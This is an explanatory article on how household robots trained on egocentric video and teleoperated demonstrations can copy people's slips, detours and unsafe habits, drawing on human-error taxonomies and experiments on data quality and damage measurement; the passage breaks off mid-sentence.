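# How household robots can infer what people want from biased demonstrations

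## What does a household robot learn from people, and what must it infer?

A household robot is meant to do chores in people's homes, such as washing dishes, folding laundry or carrying things between rooms. Engineers cannot write down every movement these chores require, so they train robots on recordings of people. Some recordings are egocentric video, filmed by a camera that a person wears, usually on the head, while doing the chore by hand. Others come from teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls a robot to do the chore while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and movements. In both cases, the person is called the demonstrator and each recording is called a demonstration.

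Demonstrators spill things, hurry, and do chores the way they have always done them. Some of these faults are random and cancel out over many recordings. Others are systematic biases, which recur in the same direction and so remain however many recordings are added. A useful robot has to use recordings that mix wanted and unwanted behavior to infer what people wanted.

### Filming chores for pay

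By 2026, filming one's own housework had become a form of gig work. Yang reported in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that micro1, a company in Palo Alto, had about 4,000 people in 71 countries sending in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Each gets a head mount and a list of tasks (cooking, cleaning, gardening, pet care) and must submit at least ten hours a week. The company's head of robotics data thinks the field needs "probably billions of hours". The delivery firm DoorDash launched an app in March 2026 that pays couriers to film themselves loading a dishwasher or folding clothes, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026).

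Yang put the usual wage at $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. But according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a woman in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes earns 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, per hour of video. Some buyers pay more for video from American homes because they expect Americans to buy the first robots. Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told Yang that kitchens and even broomsticks in India are very different from those in the United States.

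The instructions mostly concern how the video looks. In its advertisement for the work, *House Chores Video Assistant*, micro1 offers $6 an hour and asks applicants to wear a phone on a headband and keep the recording area clean and well lit. In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, WIRED writer Reece Rogers describes trying three platforms and earning $21.55 that week. One of them, Luel, paid $6.60 per hour of video and required hands to be visible 95 percent of the time. It rejected his five minutes of dishwashing because his hands showed in only 83 percent of the sampled frames, then reversed the decision and paid him 55 cents. Another platform, Waffle Video, paid $25 per hour of video and asked for liquids to be poured into clear containers so that the level would be visible.

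None of the rules Rogers lists concerns whether the person handled the knife or the hot pan safely, and some of them change how people do the chore. Rogers hunched over his cucumber so that the phone on his forehead would catch all ten fingers. Dawn reported that at an Objectways studio furnished as an apartment, a 21-year-old engineering graduate folds towels for about 90 videos a day, sometimes sitting and sometimes standing, on nearly every part of the bed. People don't normally fold towels that way at home. These oddities are small, but they recur in the data for reasons unrelated to the chore.

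The companies gather thousands of uploaded clips, run hand-tracking software over them, look for patterns and sell the package to robot makers, as Rogers explained in KAZU's *He filmed himself doing household tasks — for AI robots* (2026). But Rajalingam can use only about half of the footage his contractors submit.

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people, with 17 percent of the hours filmed in households and the rest in workplaces. Contributors film a named task without a script, in their own surroundings and with their own tools. Software then keeps only the stretches in which the hands perform the named task, and drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of view. For privacy, it also cuts every frame in which it detects a child, with a five-second margin, and the company behind the collection removes the sound.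 These rules are sensible, but a robot trained on the collection would see people moving about a kitchen with almost no sign of the children they were moving around. It also would not hear what people say when they make a mistake.

### Driving a robot by remote control

Teleoperation is slower and much more expensive. In one experiment that Amirian and colleagues cite, people gave 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a June 2026 article in the Miami Herald, describes Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco startup Encord, who can spend eight hours a day repeatedly pouring a cup of coffee with robot arms. He moves a pair of mechanical controllers, and the nearby arms lift the pot, pour, and put it back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug by hand and starts again,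 hundreds of times, sometimes with the mug moved or the counter rearranged. Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 per hour of this data.

The money buys a record of actions as the robot itself performs them. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that while the operator works, the computer stores the robot's state and images from cameras, often mounted on the robot. A head camera cannot record how hard a hand squeezes, but a robot's own sensors can register something much closer to it. Every stored movement is also one that this robot is able to make.

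The operator, though, perceives less than a person at the sink does. Flores can watch the arms directly, but operators of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, wear a virtual-reality headset and hold two motion controllers. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* points out that such a headset does not let them feel whether a surface is soft or hard. Potter likewise complains that in teleoperation generally, operators often get no sense of touch from the object. So when a recording shows the gripper moving slowly towards a glass, the operator may have wanted to be careful, or may have been unable to tell how far away the glass was.

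Flores still spills often, and he deletes those attempts. He says a recording is also bad data if it contains more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds. This filtering keeps risky pours that happened to end well, and a practised operator will have more of those than spills.

### Copying actions and inferring objectives

Researchers usually use the recordings for imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A policy is a rule, in practice a large neural network, that picks an action based on what the robot observes. Potter describes the most direct version, behavioural cloning. The network receives the robot's state and camera images from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. The training program compares the prediction with what the robot did under the operator's control, adjusts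 the network to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection. Egocentric video contains no joint angles, so researchers who want to imitate it have to track the hands and translate their motion into robot movements.

Nowhere in this procedure does anyone state what the chore is for. That matters little as long as the robot works under the conditions of the recording. It matters more when something differs:

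- The body. A person holds a hot mug by the handle to avoid a burn. A steel gripper has no such reason, but does have reasons of its own, such as a weak grip on anything round.
- The kitchen. If the table stands where the demonstrator used to walk, the robot needs to know which parts of the old path served a purpose.
- The user. The demonstrator may live alone, while the family that buys the robot has a baby.

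More varied data solves part of this. Amirian and colleagues review experiments in which policies trained in 32 environments, with 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded about 90 percent of the time with new objects in new places. Training on varied data teaches a policy to ignore details that change between environments, such as the wallpaper, but it can't teach the policy to ignore a bias that most people share, because that bias appears in all 32 environments.

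The alternative is to give the robot an objective, also called a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions by how well they match what the demonstrator wants. If the score favours getting tea to the table reasonably quickly without scalding anyone, the robot can look for movements that suit its own arms and the kitchen it is in. But few people could write down such a score with the right weight on each goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the objective from behaviour. The program considers many possible objectives, works out how a person with each one would probably act, and favours those under which the recorded actions were likely.

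To infer what people want from what they do, a robot needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn objectives into actions. In the most common model, called Boltzmann-rational, people are more likely to choose better actions than worse ones, and their errors are random. If people err in another way, the model is misspecified, and the robot can mistake an error for something the person wants.

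### A reward learned from video

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) learned a reward from household video and used it to train a real robot arm. Their approach differs somewhat from classical IRL, which usually starts from expert demonstrations on the robot itself. They took clips of a task, such as opening a microwave, from two public collections of egocentric video. Software identified the relevant objects and tracked points on them from frame to frame. They then trained a neural network to predict where each point would move next.

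To score the robot, they filmed its attempt and compared the predicted motion of each point with the motion that occurred. If $\theta_{p,t}$ is the angle between the two for point $p$ at moment $t$, the reward at that moment is

$$r_t = \sum_p \max(0, \cos\theta_{p,t}).$$

A point that moves exactly as predicted adds 1 to the reward, a point that moves 45 degrees off adds about 0.7, and a point that moves sideways or backwards adds nothing. If the robot misses the microwave's handle and pulls at air, the door stays still and the attempt earns no reward, even if the gesture looks human.

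The robot began with a policy cloned from ten teleoperated demonstrations and then practised for 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. Its success rate rose from 45 to 77 percent at opening the microwave, from 45 to 73 percent at folding a cloth and from 40 to 57 percent at wiping a counter. With VIP, an earlier method that scores a scene by how close it seems to the end of the task, the rates fell to 23, 8 and 22 percent respectively. In one run VIP's reward led the arm to skip the first corner of the cloth and hover over the opposite one, where successful folds end. The averages come from three training runs per task, and the microwave results in particular varied a lot between runs.

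VIP and its relatives count the frames that remain until the end of a video. If the demonstrator stops halfway to answer the door, every scene before the interruption looks further from the goal than it was, and therefore worse. In Verghese and Atkeson's method, the pause distorts the score only when it happens. The choice of what to measure can therefore limit the harm from a demonstrator's hesitation without anyone having to detect it.

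It does not do this for failings in general. Verghese and Atkeson describe their network as learning the demonstrators' preferences, but it predicts how objects tend to move when people handle them. The difference is harmless when people mostly move an object well. But if the same network were trained on people who carry hot pans carelessly, the robot would be rewarded for carrying them carelessly too.

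### The kettle

Suppose a recording shows a person carrying a boiling kettle across a room. The person takes the short route through a toddler's play area instead of the longer route around it, and puts the kettle down without spilling anything.

A robot could conclude that this person cares more about saving a few seconds than about the risk of a scald, in which case it should hurry with other hot things too. Or the route may be a habit, formed before there was a child in the house and now triggered by the sight of the kettle and the table. Or it may have been a slip, in which the person meant to go around but was thinking about something else and noticed halfway. The kettle follows the same path in all three cases. The person's other behaviour, such as what they do on days when the child is sitting on the mat, might distinguish the three, but a 20-second clip doesn't show other days, and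 a privacy filter like HubEgo-100K's would have cut the child out.

The three explanations matter because they distinguish things that people tend to confuse when they say a robot should "learn what we want". The person took the short route, but if that was a slip, they intended something else. Rogers gives a real example of a difference between recorded behavior and intention. The app filming him taking out the trash stopped at about the two-minute mark, before he could put a new liner in the can, so the video shows him leaving the can bare, which he didn't intend.

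What a person intends can also differ from what they would endorse after a moment's thought about the relevant facts. A parent may deliberately take the short route past the child with boiling water, because the tea is late and nothing has ever gone wrong, and still say without hesitation that a robot should never do the same. A robot that inferred the parent's intention perfectly could therefore still wrongly learn to take that route.

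Behavioural cloning tries to reproduce what people did, while IRL tries to infer what they intended and succeeds only if its behavioural model is about right. Neither can establish what people would endorse on reflection without more information or a further assumption. Such assumptions are risky because it is easy to mistake one's own caution for the other person's considered view. For example, the parent might fully endorse the short route, knowing that the toddler is at nursery until four. Designers must also decide whose reflection should count, since the person filmed carrying the kettle was paid a few dollars an hour and may live on a different continent from the family whose home the robot will work in.

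## In what ways do people at home depart from what they intend?

Psychologists and safety engineers first sorted human errors to explain accidents in places such as cockpits, railways and power stations. Their categories also fit what people do in kitchens, including the short cut with the kettle. But these researchers meant the categories for investigators who already know that something went wrong, and a robot learning from a demonstration doesn't know whether anything did.

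### Sorting errors by intention

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman separated slips from mistakes. People slip when they do something other than what they intended, such as picking up the sugar when reaching for the salt. They make a mistake when the intention itself is unsuitable, as when they salt the custard because they misunderstood the recipe. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, points out that "intention" means the result the person expected in Norman's definition of a slip, but the whole plan in his definition of a mistake. The difference matters because a robot could infer the person's goal correctly and still copy a bad plan for reaching it.

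The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted behaviour by how much thinking it takes. Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic, like making the usual morning coffee. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as turning down the heat when milk starts to rise. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits and the person has to work out a plan, such as how to use a new pressure cooker without the manual.

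The psychologist James Reason combined the two ideas in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He first asks whether the person meant to act at all, since an involuntary movement isn't an error. If the person meant to act but carried out the plan wrongly, the error is a slip. If they forgot part of the plan, it is a lapse. If they followed the plan and it still failed, it is a mistake. Slips and lapses happen at Rasmussen's skill level. Mistakes happen at the rule level, when people misapply a good rule or follow a bad one, and at the knowledge level, when they improvise.

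Reason treats violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or safe practice, separately from errors. A routine violation has become the normal way of doing the job. In an optimising violation, the person breaks a known rule for another aim, such as having fun. Massaiu warns that the line between errors and violations is far from clear, partly because people can commit routine violations automatically. For example, a parent might choose the short route past the play area the first time, but take it without thinking by the hundredth.

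| Class | Kitchen example | Was the goal sound? | Was the plan sound? | What a naive robot would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Puts sugar in a guest's tea out of habit, having meant to leave it out | Yes | Yes | This guest takes sugar |
| Lapse | Takes the pan off the hob and forgets to turn off the gas | Yes | Yes | The gas should stay on |
| Rule-based mistake | Rinses raw chicken to make it safer, and splashes bacteria around the sink | Yes | No | Chicken needs rinsing |
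| Knowledge-based mistake | Runs cold water into a hot glass dish, not knowing that it may shatter | Yes | No | Cold water is a good way to cool hot glass |
| Routine violation | Wipes hands on a towel after shaping raw sausage, as always, despite knowing the advice to wash | Yes, a quick breakfast | It makes breakfast but breaks a hygiene rule | Nobody minds raw meat on hands |
| Optimising violation | Tosses a pancake high over a gas flame to amuse a child | Partly, since fun comes before safety | It works, at extra risk | Pancakes should go as high as possible |

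Slips, mistakes and violations each call for a different correction. After a slip, the robot should keep the person's plan and ignore the faulty movement. After a mistake, it should keep the person's goal and look for a better plan. A violation is harder to handle because the person chose it, so the robot has to find out whether they would want a machine to do the same.

Reason's account also conflicts with the Boltzmann-rational model, in which errors are random, because he argues that errors take recurrent and predictable forms. When attention or memory fails to specify the next action, people do whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting. Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion and estimates that it accounts for about 40 percent of absent-minded slips. For example, in 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a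 low railway bridge, killing six people.

Such slips are most likely during well-practised tasks in places that rarely change, and Reason's first example of such a place is the kitchen. A change of plan makes them even more likely. They also look competent, because the intruding action is a complete, well-organised sequence from another activity. Software that searches recordings for clumsy or hesitant movement would therefore probably miss someone putting sugar in a guest's tea by mistake.

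### What a camera can record

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, objected that most classifications mix up how an error looks with what caused it. Borrowing from genetics, he called the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists his nine basic phenotypes. A person can start or finish an action too early or too late, leave it out, repeat it, jump ahead to a later action or back to an earlier one, or insert one that wasn't in the plan. More complex forms combine these, as when a person swaps two neighbouring steps by skipping one and then jumping back to it.

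Reason's categories depend on what a person intended, but a video shows only the phenotype, or observable behavior. Suppose a video shows someone cracking four eggs and then picking up the pepper without washing their hands. The same footage could have several explanations. They may have forgotten to wash, which is a lapse, or they may believe that eggshells are clean, which is a mistake. They may know better and never bother, which is a routine violation. Or they may have looked at their hands, seen no egg on them and reasonably decided not to wash.

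Massaiu argues that an error is always a judgement, made by comparing an event with some standard of correct performance. Leaving out the salt, for example, is an omission only if the recipe called for salt, and the video doesn't show the recipe.

Observers who share a standard can agree well on which errors people make. In *The complexity of the relationship between neuropsychological deficits and impairment*, Bieńkiewicz, Brandi and colleagues (2015) filmed stroke patients and healthy people making two cups of tea to a set recipe. Two researchers scored every video for errors such as adding a second tea bag to a cup, switching on the kettle before filling it, or picking up a tea bag and then pausing for a long time. Their error counts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The causes of the errors were much less clear. Patients with damage to the left and right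 sides of the brain behaved similarly, but Bieńkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the underlying mechanisms might differ. The evidence for a difference is modest, since the deficits that went with poor performance overlapped a good deal between the two groups.

Bolton tries to connect the visible form of an error with its cause. His method starts from a task model, a formal description of the steps in a task and the conditions for beginning, repeating or ending each one. It then finds where the person departed from the model and identifies which condition they failed to attend to. If someone keeps stirring after the sauce has thickened, they probably missed the sign to stop. The method assumes that the person is trained and is trying to do the task properly, so it covers slips but not mistakes or violations.

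### Breakfast in a test kitchen

The best measurements of how often people depart from safe practice while cooking come from a five-year project for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the final year, described in *Food Safety Consumer Research Project* (Cates, Viator and colleagues, 2023), 251 people in Raleigh, North Carolina, each made breakfast for two: sausage patties from a roll of raw pork, eggs cooked however they liked, and a fruit salad with cantaloupe. Eight cameras recorded each kitchen. The researchers told participants that the study was a test of new packaging, and revealed its real purpose only after interviewing them. They had mixed a harmless, traceable strain of bacteria into the sausage to see where it ended up.

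Half of the participants got sausage with a redesigned safety label, which had no detectable effect on handwashing, cleaning or thermometer use. The figures that USDA (2023) publicised come from the control group, the other 125 people, who got the ordinary labels. In that group, 87 percent said they had washed their hands before starting to cook, but the cameras showed 44 percent attempting to wash them.

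Both numbers appear in the report, but a strict coding rule accounts for some of the gap. The coders recorded participants as not having washed their hands if they touched anything in the kitchen first. Someone who opened cupboards looking for a pan, then washed their hands before taking out the food, would count as a non-washer but could honestly say they had washed. A quarter of participants had used hand sanitiser at the door. In two earlier years, when there was no sanitiser and staff walked people around the kitchen first, more than 70 percent tried to wash.

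The figures for the cooking itself are worse, and they don't depend on that rule. By the coders' count, the control group should have washed their hands 1,260 times while cooking, for instance between handling raw sausage and touching something else. They attempted it 215 times, or 17 percent. Of these attempts, 96 percent left out part of the procedure recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually because people rubbed their hands with soap for less than 20 seconds. On average, they rubbed for ten. Half of the group used a food thermometer on the sausage, and half of those people checked every patty. Across both groups, people inserted the thermometer correctly, through the side, in only 7 percent of the patties they checked. Afterwards the researchers found bacteria from the sausage in the sinks of 34 percent of the control group and on the cut cantaloupe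 of 26 percent.

Chapman's *Comparing and Contrasting Consumer Risk Perception and Their Food Safety Practices* reports that people wash their hands only about 30 percent of the time after handling raw meat or poultry, and that about 1.2 percent meet the CDC's recommendations.

People may be even less careful at home. Of 116 participants who owned a thermometer and used one in the test kitchen, 51 said they don't usually use one for sausage patties. People who film their chores for pay also know that someone will watch, so they may be more careful than usual in their recordings. However, the Raleigh participants were working in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the researchers recruited them through advertisements, mostly on social media, and excluded anyone over 64.

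In the interviews, people gave different explanations for the same omission. Of the 28 who admitted that they hadn't washed their hands before cooking, 15 said they forgot and two were confident that their hands were clean. Of the 40 who admitted not washing them after cracking eggs, 11 said they had got no egg on their hands and nine hadn't thought about it. For the cantaloupe, 74 percent of participants said they knew the advice to wash it before cutting, but only 25 percent tried. If they answered truthfully, at least 49 percent knew the advice and didn't follow it, so ignorance can't explain most of the unwashed melons. The figures don't show whether these people forgot or couldn't be bothered.

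Some departures from official advice aren't errors by the person's own standard. The Food and Drug Administration recommends cooking eggs until the yolk is firm, but most people who fried their eggs left the yolk runny because they prefer it that way. Many didn't know of the recommendation, though there is little reason to think they would all switch to firm yolks if they did. A robot that corrected every departure from government advice would often cook eggs in a way people don't want. That might still be right in some homes, because a quarter of the participants lived with someone at higher risk from foodborne illness, such as a young child or a pregnant woman.

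Rinsing chicken looks more like a real mistake. Chapman reports an earlier experiment in the series with people who said they normally wash poultry. In the control group, 61 percent rinsed their raw chicken, compared with 7 percent of those who had received food safety messages. Such a large difference suggests that many people rinse chicken because they believe it helps, and stop when someone tells them otherwise. The handwashing instruction on the breakfast label had no such effect, perhaps because people already knew they should wash their hands, or because few people read sausage labels closely. Telling someone a fact and watching what they do next is a fairly good way to detect a mistaken belief, but a robot can't do this with a stored recording.

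### Slips among healthy adults

Studies of everyday tasks give much lower rates for errors of execution. Most of these studies concern stroke or dementia and include healthy people only for comparison, so the healthy samples tend to be small. In *Effects of Stroke on Ipsilesional End-Effector Kinematics*, healthy participants made an average of 0.61 errors per cup of tea. Each cup took about eight steps, so they made roughly one error every 13 steps. About half of the errors were misjudged amounts, typically too little hot water in the mug, and most of the rest were fumbles. One healthy participant added the sugar twice.

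The error rate is even lower for a single movement. *Factors Influencing Manipulation of a Familiar Object in Patients With Limb Apraxia* reports that healthy volunteers who had to grasp a cup and then lift or turn it made errors in 70 of 2,304 trials, about 3 percent. Nearly all the errors were wrong grips or grips that they had to adjust.

These counts miss smaller inefficiencies. *Subtle Inefficiencies in Everyday Tasks are Significantly More Frequent* (McKniff, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) examined "micro-errors", meaning inefficient reaches, touches and extra movements, in 89 people over 65 who made a breakfast and a lunch. People with mild cognitive impairment made more of them than people without it. Healthy older adults also make more errors on such tasks than younger adults and take longer, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Virtual Kitchen Challenge—Version 2* (Kaplan,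 McKniff and colleagues, 2026). Finding micro-errors takes video, detailed scoring instructions and trained coders, which would be expensive for thousands of hours of recordings.

The tea-making figures show how often people failed, per step, to do what they were trying to do, while the handwashing figures show how often they failed to meet an official standard when it applied. Although the measures differ, 83 percent is much higher than 3 or 8 percent. If the kitchens in Raleigh are at all typical, a collection of cooking videos will contain far more smooth, repeated breaches of hygiene than spills and fumbles, so the operator in San Francisco who deletes his spilled coffee is removing the rarer problem.

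### A robot that knows Reason's classes

Some researchers have worked on bringing Reason's classes into a robot's reasoning. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology, which in computing means a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with logical rules that software can apply. A scenario gives each person or machine a role, which sets expectations about behaviour. An observer compares what someone does with those expectations and interprets it as either a confirmation or a contradiction. The behaviour belongs to one of three classes: task-oriented, deviation or deception. A program can use the rules to deduce, for example, that a deviation always leads to a contradiction.

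In the main example, a factory worker and a robot are collecting parts for a kit when the worker skips a bin. The robot has the expected sequence of steps, so it classifies the skip as a deviation and checks the kit against its task model. It is then supposed to judge whether the skip was accidental or deliberate before fetching the missing part, reminding the worker or reporting a safety problem. Ellis and colleagues note that the worker may have forgotten the part (a lapse), wrongly believed that this kit didn't need it (a rule-based mistake), or skipped it to save time (a violation).

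OntoPret can't yet tell slips, lapses, mistakes and violations apart. Reason's scheme guided its design, but OntoPret has no classes for them, and none of its published rules leads from an observation to one of them. Ellis and colleagues have not yet connected it to a reasoning program or tested it on data. For now it only gives a robot a way to record that something unexpected happened.

Another problem with applying the idea in a home is that hardly anyone has a written procedure for making breakfast, whereas a factory has a parts list for each kit. If the robot learned its expectations from demonstrations instead, it would expect any shortcut that most people take. After watching the breakfasts in Raleigh, it might well classify washing one's hands after touching raw sausage as a deviation.

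### What the categories leave out

Reason's questions begin once somebody has decided that an error occurred. For a robot, the first possibility to consider is that there was no error and the person wanted exactly what they did, like the people with their runny yolks. A usable scheme has to include that possibility and weigh it against the others, and for that it needs probabilities. Let $c$ stand for an explanation (a slip, a lapse, a mistake, a violation or a plain preference), $x$ for the recorded behaviour and $s$ for the situation. Bayes' rule then gives

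$$P(c \mid x, s) \propto P(x \mid c, s)\,P(c \mid s).$$

The robot needs to estimate the left side, which is the probability of each explanation given the recording. The first term on the right is the probability of the behaviour under that explanation, and the second is how common the explanation is in such situations, before the recording is taken into account.

An omission often doesn't help a robot tell one explanation from another. A person who has forgotten to wash, one who can't be bothered and one who thinks it unnecessary all fail to wash, so the likelihood of the omission is about the same under each explanation and cancels out. The answer then depends entirely on how common each explanation is, which the taxonomies don't include. Reason's 40 percent is a share of slips, so it doesn't help to decide whether an omission was a slip in the first place.

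He does describe conditions that should shift the odds. A phone call in the middle of a task makes it more likely that a missing step was forgotten, and a robot could use that if the call is on the recording. But he doesn't say how much more likely. Engineers who assess the reliability of nuclear plants do work with failure probabilities for elementary tasks such as reading a meter. But as Massaiu explains, they define failure as the operator not performing a function, whatever the operator was trying to do.

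The interviews in Raleigh don't provide the missing numbers, because most of the people who hadn't washed before cooking were never asked why. The cameras showed 143 such people, but most of them told the interviewers that they had washed. Of the 28 who admitted that they hadn't, 15 said they had forgotten.

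## Do robots copy people's detours and unsafe practices?

In two 2026 studies, robots copied a good deal of what people did wrong, which suggests that robot makers can't rely on training with many demonstrations to remove people's faults. One study looked at needless detours and the other at damage to household objects. In each, researchers trained the same network on collections of demonstrations that contained different amounts of the fault, then compared the resulting robots.

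### Detours in the training data

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) studied detours on a real two-armed robot. According to Yicai Global's *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, Maniformer is a unit of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot and supplies training data to other companies. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that clean data matters.

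The team started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They trained four versions of it further on a simple task in which the right arm moves a block and then the left arm does the same. Each version learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent contained pauses and detours. These flawed demonstrations had wrist paths 33 percent longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high in shaky movements).

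| Share of detour demonstrations | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of trained robot (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of trained robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Robot's time to finish (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

Between the first column and the last, the average path grew by 21.5 centimetres in the demonstrations and by 19.4 centimetres in the robot's own attempts. The robot therefore kept about 90 percent of the added distance, but only about 45 percent of the added jerk. It also took 29 percent longer to finish. Nearly half of that delay had already appeared when one demonstration in five contained detours. The robot's jerk had hardly changed at that point, so a check of smoothness alone would not have revealed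 the problem.

The robot didn't reproduce the pauses. Its brief slowdowns followed no clear pattern, but it sped up and slowed down more often, and its count of direction reversals rose from 3.2 to 10. The team suspects that these changes come from how the policy plans. It produces a short run of movements, carries them out, and then produces the next run. If the demonstrators sometimes paused and sometimes carried on in the same situation, consecutive runs may have different speeds. The speed mismatch where runs meet did grow with the share of detours, but the team offers this explanation as a conjecture.

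The team deliberately put detours into the training sets, so the experiment measures how much of a detour the robot reproduces after training, not how often operators take one. It also covers only one task and one model. The robot never estimated what the operators were trying to do, so it could not treat the extra distance as unwanted.

### Why jitter fades and detours stay

Suppose that $a^*$ is the movement an efficient operator would make at some point in the task, $d$ is the sideways push of a detour, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shake. The recorded movement is

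$$a = a^* + z\,d + \varepsilon,$$

where $z$ is 1 in a demonstration with the detour and 0 in one without it. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average movement for whatever it observes. If a share $p$ of the demonstrations contain the detour, the average given the observation $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid o] = a^* + p\,d.$$

The shakes go in different directions in different demonstrations, so they average to zero. The detours go the same way, so the robot keeps them in proportion to how common they are. They would cancel only if about as many operators swung left as right. The formula is a rough guide, because $\pi_{0.5}$ samples from a range of plausible movements instead of outputting their average. But a policy that samples well would still take the detour about as often as the operators did.

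The jerk measure also heavily weights small, fast movements. A one-millimetre tremor repeated five times a second has about 80 times the peak jerk of a ten-centimetre swing out and back that takes two seconds. A policy can therefore remove much of the jerk by leaving out tiny shakes, even if it still copies the whole swing. For the same reason, smoothing the demonstrations with a filter would leave most of the wasted distance in place.

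Faults that average to zero can still do harm. In another experiment, the Maniformer team added fixed errors to the joint angles in the recordings, to imitate data from robots whose joints have different zero positions. The robot had to pass a test tube from one arm to the other and insert it in a rack. With clean recordings, it succeeded in this part of the task 63 percent of the time. When every recording had an error and the errors didn't cancel, the rate was 27 percent. When positive and negative errors cancelled across the collection, the rate was still only 20 percent, because each recording was as wrong as before.

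Success returned to 67 percent when a quarter of the recordings were clean, even though the errors in the rest didn't cancel out. The team thinks the network then relied more on the camera images than on the joint readings. This is encouraging for anyone with a large, flawed collection and a small, careful one. But the camera images gave the network independent information about the arm's position, and it has no comparable information about whether a detour was necessary.

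### When the operator knows more than the camera

A robot can also go wrong by copying movements that were entirely sensible. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's initial view and asked for the robot to pick it up with the nearer arm. They collected demonstrations in three ways and tested each resulting policy 30 times:

- The operator stood in the room and could see the block. The trained robot chose the correct arm 50 percent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.
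- The operator's view matched the robot's, but the operator already knew where the block was. The robot chose correctly 53 percent of the time.
- The operator first made the robot lean over and look, and only then chose an arm. The robot chose correctly every time.

The third robot also picked up and placed the block more often, in 18 of 30 trials compared with 10 and 12 for the others. The operators in the first two groups made no error, but they chose the right arm using information that the recordings didn't contain. The robots therefore had nothing to base the choice on, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) similarly argues that when beginners control robot hands, their demonstrations can be consistent given what they see but look inconsistent given the policy's input.

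Leaning over to look takes time and lengthens the path, so it looks like a fault by the measures in the detour experiment. The team recommends rejecting demonstrations with inefficient paths but keeping movements that gather information. Applying that rule requires knowing why the operator moved.

### Movements that the controls cause

Operators often move inefficiently because of the equipment. When the robot's response lags, they overshoot, wait to see what happened, and then reverse. In Maniformer's simulated reaching task with a two-centimetre target, adding 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, and adding 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Reducing the total delay below roughly 100 milliseconds made little further difference.

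Awkward controls have a similar effect. An operator who must use the same hand controllers for the robot's arms, waist, head and wheels has to move these parts one at a time. Picking something up from the floor and putting it on a table behind the robot took a median of 35.7 seconds this way, compared with 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the operator's headset steered the head and wheels.

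Stiff control can also make an operator seem rougher than they are. A robot that rigidly follows commanded positions will strain the hinge when the operator's path doesn't quite match the arc of the door. In representative recordings, the peak force on a door was 120.5 newtons with rigid control and 34.6 with control that yielded to contact. A robot that took the recorded force as a sign of what the operator wanted might infer that people prefer doors to be opened forcefully.

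These control tests show where the extra movements and forces come from, but not whether robots copy them, because the team didn't train policies on the recordings. In *RUMI*, Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026) did train policies on recordings to study grip force, using a simulated packing task with a fragile light bulb and a heavy transformer block. Operators used a handheld device shaped like the robot's gripper. In one condition, the device locked when the simulated gripper touched something, so operators felt resistance and could control how hard to squeeze. In the other, they set the gripper's width and judged the grip by eye.

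When operators could feel the resistance, they squeezed the bulb with 5.66 newtons on average and the block with 22.82. The policy trained on their demonstrations used 5.42 and 19.86 newtons, and packed the bulb successfully in 94 percent of attempts. Without the resistance, operators squeezed the bulb with 18.46 newtons, slightly harder than the block, and the trained policy exceeded the bulb's 10-newton breaking point in every attempt. The two conditions also differed in how operators commanded the grip, so the missing sense of touch may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap probably doesn't mean that one group cared about the bulb and the other didn't.

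### Measuring damage

Unlike a detour, which wastes time, an unsafe practice can break things. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures damage in simulated homes, whereas most simulators record only whether the robot finished the task. The tool gives the robot and each object a starting health of 100, which falls with mechanical, thermal or fluid damage.

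For mechanical damage, the program takes the contact forces on an object and splits them into a part along the direction in which the object is accelerating, $F_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $F_\perp$. The first is large in knocks and drops, and the second in squeezing or pressing. The damage at each moment is

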